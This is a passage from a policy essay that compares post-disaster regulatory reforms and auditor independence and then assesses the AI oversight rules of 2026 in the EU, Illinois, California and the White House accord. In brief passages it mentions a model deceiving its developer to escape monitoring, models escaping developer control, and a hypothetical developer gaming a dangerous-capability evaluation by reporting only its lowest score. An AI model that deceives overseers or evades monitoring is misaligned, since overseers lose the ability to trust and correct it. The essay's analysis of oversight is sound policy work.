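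Japan's reform stands out for strengthening the regulator's power to refuse. The old agency had no clear authority to hold existing plants to new standards. The reform supplied that authority and required reactors to pass a new review before restarting, so they stayed shut if the regulator had doubts or was slow. The two Sendai reactors closed in 2020 because the NRA declined to extend a deadline. When the FAA responded to the Lion Air crash, by contrast, the 737 MAX was already in service and would keep flying unless someone grounded it. An official under pressure can withhold permission more easily than ground a fleet. The NRA gave up some of this advantage in August 2026, when it let reactors run for up to five years without their anti-terrorism facilities.

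The reforms also differed in how well they protected individual regulators. Commissioner Akira Ishiwatari voted in public against the Japanese government's plan for older reactors, and the prime minister could not lawfully dismiss him for that vote. In Alaska, the administration put the top offshore safety regulator on leave after he complained publicly about staffing. Its reasons are unclear, however, and a regional official's position is not equivalent to a commissioner's.

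The offshore break-up was the only reform that a single official could undo. Congress and the Diet later weakened parts of their own statutes, but they had to vote on bills that opponents could contest.

Removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry was a weaker sign of effective reform than reformers might have expected, because the regulator still works for a government that may want to promote that industry. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has no such duty, but it deferred to the government on how long reactors should run.

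None of the three reforms meets the criterion for checking facts, so that criterion can't explain why one did better than another. Weak fact-checking may still be the most important weakness they share.

### What counts as cosmetic

A reform is cosmetic if it changes the form of oversight but leaves decisions, information and incentives as they were. A reader can test this by taking one hard decision, such as whether to delay a profitable product, and checking whether the reform changed who makes it, what that person knows or what happens to them if they refuse to approve the product.

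The renaming of the Minerals Management Service in June 2010 fits the definition of a cosmetic reform, since largely the same people continued to both lease the seabed and police the drilling. Parts of Boeing's reorganisation also fit, because some engineers in the certification unit officially had new supervisors but still answered to their old ones. The early version of Japan's no-return rule very nearly fits too, because it reportedly bound only seven of the new regulator's 485 staff. The rule became a real constraint when the five-year exception lapsed.

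Other parts of the reforms were plainly not cosmetic. The 2020 Act gave FAA engineers information about automatic flight systems that Boeing could previously withhold, and the repeal of the 2018 rules let them retain a finding, rather than delegate it, without first proving a fault. Offshore, inspectors began watching blowout preventer tests on the rig. In Japan, the power to require backfitting changed decisions worth billions of yen.

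The 2011 separation of leasing from safety was somewhere between effective and cosmetic. The safety bureau's director no longer had leases to sell, which changed the director's incentives, but the director's powers and information stayed the same.

A change can also be real and miss the problem, as the door plug accident showed of the FAA's takeover of final approvals.

### Why years without a disaster prove little

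The absence of a major disaster in the Gulf since 2010 is weak evidence that the offshore reforms worked, and the same is true in any industry where disasters are rare. If disasters occur independently and on average once every 30 years, the chance of having none in 15 years is e^(−15/30), or about 61 per cent, even if a reform had no effect.

If the reform halved the risk, to one disaster in 60 years, the chance of 15 years without a disaster rises to e^(−15/60), or about 78 per cent. Someone who first thought the reform equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing should, after those 15 years, put the chance that it worked at about 56 per cent, only six points higher than before. Under the old risk, the chance of having no disasters would fall to one in 20 only after about 90 years.

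By the same arithmetic, a reform that halves the risk still leaves a 22 per cent chance of at least one disaster in 15 years, so a disaster after a reform is not enough to conclude that the reform failed.

Real records are harder to interpret than this because exposure to risk changes. It fell in the Gulf when companies removed old platforms. Most of Japan's reactors also stood idle for much of the decade after Fukushima, which made a meltdown less likely.

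### Measures that reveal more

A regulator can learn far more from events that happen often than from events that happen once in a generation. Suppose it repeats 400 of a company's measurements each year, and the share with serious errors falls from 10 per cent (40 cases) one year to 5 per cent (20 cases) the next. A drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. Two years of checking would therefore give the regulator evidence of a real improvement that it could not get from a lifetime of disaster records, although it would still have to argue that fewer errors mean fewer disasters.

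The most useful measure is probably how often an independent repeat of a company's work gives a different result. Other useful measures are how often officials refuse a request or demand changes, what happens to those officials afterward, and how long complaints of pressure take to resolve.

Knowing who found each fault first also helps in judging a reform. If a company discloses a growing share of its faults itself while surprise checks find fewer hidden ones, it is probably becoming more candid. But the share can also rise because inspectors have stopped looking, in which case it is a sign of weaker oversight.

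Counts of activity, such as the FAA's factory audits or the offshore regulator's inspections, reveal the least.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Case studies can suggest that a conflict of interest distorts what checkers report, but they cannot rule out other explanations. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

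The system had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and anyone who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

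The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half, chosen at random, under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, so the plant controlled neither the choice nor the money.
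- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below that limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file a false reading of this kind. The most telling result is that audit firms working under both sets of rules in the same season reported more honestly where the plant had not hired them, which means that the improvement did not come from finding better auditors.

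About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 per cent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain, because capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

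Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports changed behaviour at the dirtiest plants because the regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the plant was just over it.

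The experiment could not show which of the four parts made audits more accurate, because every plant in the treated group got the whole package. One clue is that reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, though the plants were getting cleaner at the time. Another comes from late in the study, when the colleges made surprise visits to some plants still under the old rules. Auditors who had recently been through one of these visits seem to have reported more accurately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who expects repeat readings still has reason to be lenient if leniency brings in clients.

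### How far the result transfers

Under the old rules, an auditor in Gujarat was in some ways more independent than a Boeing unit member. The auditor could lose one client and keep a dozen others, whereas the unit member depends on a single employer. If the auditor's weaker dependence led to false readings in more than a quarter of cases, it is reasonable to worry about the unit member's much stronger one. This doesn't mean a quarter of Boeing's findings are false, since aircraft engineers have to consider professional standards, personal liability and passengers' safety.

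The system is hard to copy mainly because some certification questions depend on judgment rather than measurement. Technicians who sample the same smokestack a week apart should get similar numbers, but engineers may honestly disagree about whether pilots will recognise a software fault in time, and no repeat measurement will settle it. Still, much of what regulators check can be rechecked much like pollution readings. An inspector can count bolts, retest a blowout preventer or rerun a simulation from the original files. At Hamaoka, a regulator could have randomly rechecked how Chubu chose its seismic waves in much the same way.

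Random assignment also requires enough qualified outside auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than the experiment needed, but the people who understand an airliner's flight controls mostly work for the company that built it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, the regulator could assign them for several years instead of one. Longer assignments would help more with offshore safety management audits, for which many qualified outsiders exist, than with novel flight software.

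The plants were also small or medium-sized, and the study lasted two years. A large manufacturer could lobby against an arrangement it disliked, and over a longer period the people repeating the checks might start colluding with the auditors.

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), Gujarat's pollution board approved the reform in 2012 and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, once the High Court agreed. By 2019 it still had not introduced the on-site repeat checks. Officials gave 3ie no reason, though money, staff and the influence of existing auditors are plausible ones. Software could handle the measures the board adopted, but the repeat checks required sending someone back to the plant. Without those checks, the board had no direct way of learning whether false reporting had returned.

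Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar systems but made no changes. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditing that also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

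### American audit reform after Enron

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor had approved. Until then, accountants had largely overseen one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, oversees the board.

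Under the Act, companies still pay their own auditors, which leaves a conflict of interest, but a committee of directors now chooses the auditor instead of the company's managers. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined to require it. The Act did restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and it made auditors subject to inspection.

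The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, not by the audit firms it inspects. The fee came to $306 million for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). An audit firm therefore cannot punish the board for a harsh report by taking its business away.

The research suggests that the inspections help. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of the evidence shows an improvement in audit quality, though it notes that the model has strong critics. Auditors give opinions on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. According to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, they gave more adverse opinions after inspectors found more deficiencies in this work.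 The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts also contained misstatements, so auditors were not just becoming more negative about every client. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody randomly assigned audits to a reformed system with inspections or to the old one. But it concerns large, complex organisations and expert judgement, so it is more relevant to Boeing or a nuclear utility. It suggests that a regulator can get better checks while the company still pays the checker, provided someone independent regularly examines the checker's work.

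The timing of those examinations matters. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that large audit firms' internal inspections are often predictable, and that audit teams put extra effort into the audits that the firm later inspected. Boeing's alternating weeks were also predictable.

### The accounting board in 2026

The board's position has become less secure. A statute created it and a fee funds it, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget every year. In January 2026 the SEC cut that budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has since approved $350 million for 2027. That would leave it with about an eighth less than in 2025. A levy protects an overseer from the companies it inspects, but the overseer is still exposed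 to pressure from any body that decides how much of the levy it may collect and spend.

The SEC also replaced most of the board in January. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms, before retiring in 2019 (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)). His career is no better evidence of bias than a Japanese commissioner's early job at a utility, and the board needs people who understand how audits go wrong. The policies are better evidence of the board's direction.

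In June the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. On 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the quality-control rule. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality-control system.

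There is a decent argument for reviewing an audit firm's systems, because one flaw in them can affect thousands of audits. FAA inspectors did harm by treating every fault at Boeing as an isolated one. But reading an audit file lets an inspector check the work directly. An inspector who mostly reviews a firm's description of its own controls may learn how the firm is meant to work rather than how well it audited a particular company. The board could do both if it kept inspecting a random sample of files large enough to show whether a good system produced good audits.

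In March the SEC advertised for staff to run a new group that will investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a sign that the SEC might also take over the board's role as the main enforcer. That could have one advantage. The law requires the board to keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag them out for that reason. The change would also leave the board with less power of its own.

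In August, the PCAOB's inspection reports on the six largest audit firms indicated better results, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). Later that month, the board was preparing to close its office for investors' concerns, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The better results may well reflect better audits, but they could also reflect gentler inspections, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which as budgets shrink and inspection methods change.

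### Can three cases separate structure from politics?

One objection is that three cases cannot support conclusions about five features. Each reform made several changes at once, and each followed a disaster that brought public anger, extra money and new experts. Any improvement in offshore drilling safety may have come from the money Congress provided for inspectors. If the NRA was tough, that may be because no Japanese official would have dared to be lenient after Fukushima.

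Political scientists have questioned whether an agency's structure explains its failures, most forcefully in the case of the offshore agency. *Why Agencies Fail*, a Middlebury College blog post, argues that when the agency hurried permits through, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. Carrigan raises similar doubts about blaming structure for the failures of the Federal Reserve before the financial crisis and of Japan's old nuclear agency. In a later chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan links the decision to break up the offshore agency to public and political attitudes. If politics produces the structure, a good structure may be a sign of political will rather than a cause of good regulation.

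The objection is largely right about the size of the effects, because nobody can calculate from these cases how much safer a statute or a fixed term makes an industry. The NRA case also supports the sceptics. The agency's position on the anti-terrorism deadline changed while its founding law did not, so something other than structure must explain the change.

The objection is weaker against claims about what caused a particular event. Burgum could merge the offshore bureaus in a day because no statute prevented it, and readers don't need a large sample to see this. Likewise, the Japanese government had political reasons for wanting older reactors to keep running, but the law allowed Ishiwatari to vote against it and keep his post.

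The Gujarat experiment answers the objection more fully, but on a narrower question. Treated and untreated plants had the same regulator, courts and politicians, and some had the same auditors. Random assignment made other differences between the groups unlikely to matter. The reform also set a fee nearly twice the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have taken the money and reported as before. The experiment is strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and rechecks a private auditor can change what the auditor reports, even when politics and expertise stay the same. It did not test whether a safety agency should sit inside an energy ministry, a choice governments are unlikely to make at random.

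## Do the AI oversight rules of 2026 have those features?

The AI rules of 2026 have some of these features, but no arrangement in Europe or the United States has them all. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, though each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The other American arrangements depend on disclosure, or on promises that a company can break without a legal penalty.

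### Who chooses the checker, and who can stop a model

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Three US states have passed similar laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed SB 53 in 2025, followed by New York with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Only Illinois makes developers hire an outsider to check whether they comply, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

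In September 2026 California added two laws about the auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The same month, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Who gets the results | Power to stop training or release | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
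| EU AI Act | The Commission, using its own staff or outside experts | Documents and the model itself, including source code | The Commission | Can demand withdrawal from the EU market; no express power over training | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | None on safety grounds | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
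| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company | None | Nothing, since neither law requires an audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No compulsory outside audit | Not applicable | The state and the public get the developer's own reports | None on safety grounds | Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure duties |
| White House accord | The company | The accord sets no terms | A committee of the company's board | Only the company | No legal penalty |
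| Embedded evaluators | The company decides whom to admit | Whatever the company agrees to show | Depends on the agreement | Only the company | It breaks a public promise |

### The European power to withdraw a model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the office finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company if it ignores the request. On paper, the EU therefore does well on the first and third tests, the power to refuse and the ability to check facts.

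However, a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. A European official who has doubts about a model must therefore act against a product that people may already be using, as the FAA had to with the 737 MAX. A recall would achieve little if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using them.

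The Commission's reach is also limited to the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, and someone could still use it in a cyberattack on European hospitals.

The EU also relies on evaluators whom the companies choose. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in 2025. The code asks developers of models with systemic risk to appoint independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission's right to run its own tests is the better safeguard, if the Commission has enough staff to run them.

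### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. A large developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

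These rules prevent crude bribery but do nothing about an auditor's wish to be hired again. The Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm may serve, whereas even Gujarat's old system required plants to change auditors after three years.

The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and public reports. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A developer could therefore set a lax threshold, stay within it and receive a clean report. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, although the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents.

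A hypothetical case shows what a good auditor could add. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can complete at least 20 per cent of a large set of dangerous tasks, and its model's true rate is 30 per cent. On a test of 50 tasks drawn at random, the model would score below 20 per cent about one time in 25. If the developer repeated the test 20 times with fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score, that score would have about a 56 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. Chubu Electric used a similar trick when selecting its seismic waves.

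An Illinois auditor could catch this by asking for the records of every run. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and it also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the auditor would have to think to ask for the records, and the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a test.

The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a version that it has redacted itself, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and if they ask for more, the developer may still redact the report. The Act exempts unredacted reports from freedom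 of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some, but it does not require developers to provide them.

This weakness is surprising and would be easy to correct. There are good reasons to keep details of a model's security from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from the officials who enforce the law.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. This is normal legal advice, but it also shows the pressure auditors will face to write reports that give officials little to follow up on.

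### Fines, fees and whistleblowers in Illinois

Illinois has one rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers things like ownership and contact details, and the agency has no power to reject it because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

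The fines for more serious violations are also small. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A developer that published unfavourable audit findings would pay no fine unless they revealed a breach of the law or of its own framework.

The fee is more promising because developers must share the agency's costs of administering the law, so funding for this work does not depend on how many models they release. The agency mainly handles emergencies and has no duty to promote AI, so it passes the second test more clearly than most of the bodies in these cases.

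Illinois also protects some whistleblowers better than the 2020 aviation law, which covers only reports of violations. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. But the protection covers only employees with these duties, so a software engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

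The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm must result from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many near misses would go unreported, although aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses in their own field.

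### California's register of auditors

California will regulate AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The company being assessed may pay the organisation at market rates. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

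Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified models, and certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature eventually dropped both provisions. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

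Dropping the defence was probably wise. The defence would have come close to delegated certification, but without a regulator able to reverse each finding. Developers would have chosen the certifier most likely to approve their models. Without the defence, however, few companies may bother to hire a verifier.

AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. From January 2029, auditors must register before anyone can sell their audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the same company within the past year. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

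Auditors must tell the company what they did not cover and where they lacked access. This is valuable because a clean report means little if the auditor never saw the relevant tests. But AB 1405 sends the report to the company, not the state. The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but outsiders will seldom know enough to complain. The American accounting board does better because it inspects auditors' work without waiting for a complaint.

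Illinois will require audits from firms that no authority has approved, while California will register firms for audits that frontier developers can decline. A workable system would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's registration of auditors. Illinois could require its auditors to hold a Californian designation, or copy California's criteria once they exist.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

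Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord "self-policing".

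According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Instead, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Even an honest auditor could therefore be applying a standard that the companies wrote for themselves.

The board committee is the accord's best feature. It resembles the directors' committees that have chosen companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal. But a public board also inspects those auditors, and investors can sue over false accounts. The accord has no equivalent of either safeguard, and the directors' main duty is normally to the company.

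Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is fair. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the signatories and set a deadline for appointing external auditors. The deadline may speed up the appointments, but it will not make the auditors independent of the companies that choose them.

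The accord leaves room for binding rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could see more than a yearly auditor. They could attend meetings and follow training as it happens, and may notice problems that would never reach a written report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants for this reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

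The commission employs its inspectors and can act on what they find, whereas an AI company that has only made a pledge decides whom to admit and can send them away. Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access, even if the company doesn't pay them. Embedded evaluators would be well informed, but they would have little protection without an agreement that fixed their term, let them take concerns to a public authority and required the company to explain publicly if it ended their access early.

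### Bodies that promote and police AI

The EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both have competing mandates, as Japan's former nuclear regulator did inside the industry ministry. The AI Office has both enforcement and innovation staff, and it belongs to the Commission's digital policy department, which also funds AI research and encourages European companies to use AI. CAISI tests models for national security risks, but its mission also includes defending American AI companies against burdensome foreign regulation. It is part of the Department of Commerce, whose purpose is to help American business.

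This placement is defensible. CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on cooperation, and companies may share an unreleased model more readily with a body they do not fear. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a long record of careful measurement for industry. A new agency would also have to compete for the same few specialists and build its own links with companies. The American offshore safety bureau struggled with similar problems for years after the break-up.

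The defence works better for CAISI than for the AI Office. CAISI cannot refuse anything, so a conflict of interest could mainly affect what it tests and publishes. The AI Office helps decide whether a European business must do without a model it relies on, and colleagues in the same department want such businesses to use more AI. Moving the office would not entirely remove the conflict, because the Commission as a whole promotes European industry and takes the formal decisions. As a partial check, the Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to alert the office to a systemic risk. The Commission could strengthen this check by publishing redacted versions of the panel's alerts and explaining why it did or did not act on them.

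Secrecy is a further problem with government testing in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can give the government early access to advanced models. In the order, the government asks for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September a coalition of advocates urged the White House to publish the confidential framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The government has to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train models to pass them. It could still publish the rules for choosing which models to test and what happens when one fails.

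### How easily could someone undo these rules?

The voluntary arrangements fail the fifth test because a company can leave them at any time. CAISI is not secure either, because the Commerce Department changed the center's name and mission in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, much as successive Interior secretaries reorganized the offshore regulator.

The state laws are harder to repeal, but Congress could override them. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois allows developers to follow a federal rule instead of its own, if the federal rule requires audits that are at least equivalent. The accord would not qualify as it stands, because it imposes no requirements.

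Changing the EU's powers would require its member states and Parliament to amend legislation, which they have already done once. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models, but the delay shows that legislators will move a deadline when industry is not ready for it, as Congress did with the MAX's alerting deadline.

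### Where the comparison with certification breaks down

No authority in these arrangements certifies that a frontier model is safe. The FAA could take back final approval of the 737 MAX because that power was originally its own. Illinois has no equivalent power to reclaim, so an alarming audit has no automatic consequence. Only a lawsuit or the developer's own decision would change anything. One benefit of having no certifying authority is that a company cannot present an auditor's opinion as the state's approval. California's laws require the state to publish disclaimers to that effect.

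AI auditors also lack a settled technical standard. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts, but there is no accepted figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many tests are enough to rule it out. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, whereas AI auditors will often have to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. The developer may change those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

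An AI model is easier to change than an aircraft. Each finished 737 must match an approved design, but a developer can retrain a model after release, loosen its safeguards or connect it to new tools. In Illinois, the developer's own framework describes when a change is substantial enough to need a new public report. The FAA had a similar weakness when it relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. A yearly audit may also come too late, because a developer that releases a new model every three months will have released several before the next audit.

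A model can also be dangerous before it is sold if it escapes the developer's control or someone steals it. Certification at the point of sale would miss these risks. Illinois addresses them by requiring developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, though these are again the developers' own assessments.

Some of the differences make oversight easier. Several teams can test identical copies of a model at once, whereas crash-testing an airliner is extremely expensive. A developer can also log every test it runs. Repeating a random sample of those tests would be much simpler than returning to a factory to measure smoke, as long as the checker has access to the same version of the model and enough computing power.

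### Proposals for stronger audits

The most developed recent proposal comes from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads a non-profit institute on AI auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues argue that people cannot tell from published documents whether a developer's safety claims are true, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and takes expertise to interpret. They want outsiders to have deep but secure access to confidential information, so that they can verify those claims and compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards.

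They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale is useful because the word "audit" in the accord and in state law could mean anything from reading policies to rerunning tests. If auditors had to state the level they had reached, it would be harder to present a shallow audit as a thorough one.

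Even with the levels, a developer could buy a demanding audit from a firm that depends on its business. Illinois already plans to charge developers a fee. It could collect the cost of audits in the same way, draw up a list of qualified firms and assign one to each developer for several years. A separate team could then repeat a sample of the tests.

One objection is cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency that will run the state's register estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot for a list of auditors, and inspecting their work would cost more. Developers have a much weaker case for objecting to the cost, since a $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of annual revenue from the smallest company that Illinois covers. The same audit would be a serious expense for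 small firms, which is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because an auditor with access to a model's weights or security plans is another person a foreign government could bribe or hack. Reading rooms on the developer's premises reduce that risk, and Illinois allows them. But an auditor who isn't allowed to copy anything cannot easily prove later what the evidence showed. California's register will require auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. Secrecy and record-keeping are compatible if the developer stores a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on and the state can open it in a dispute.

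The supply of experts may be the tightest limit. As in aviation, many of the people who know the product best work for the companies that make it. Strict rules on past and future employment would shrink the supply further, which is the best argument for California's decision to drop the 12-month ban on joining a company after auditing it. But without the ban, an auditor can write a lenient report and start work for the company a month later. A ban limited to lead auditors would deter few recruits and protect the judgements that matter most. Junior staff could still move freely, and governments could train more of them by paying for the repeat tests.

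## Can AI oversight be designed well before a disaster?

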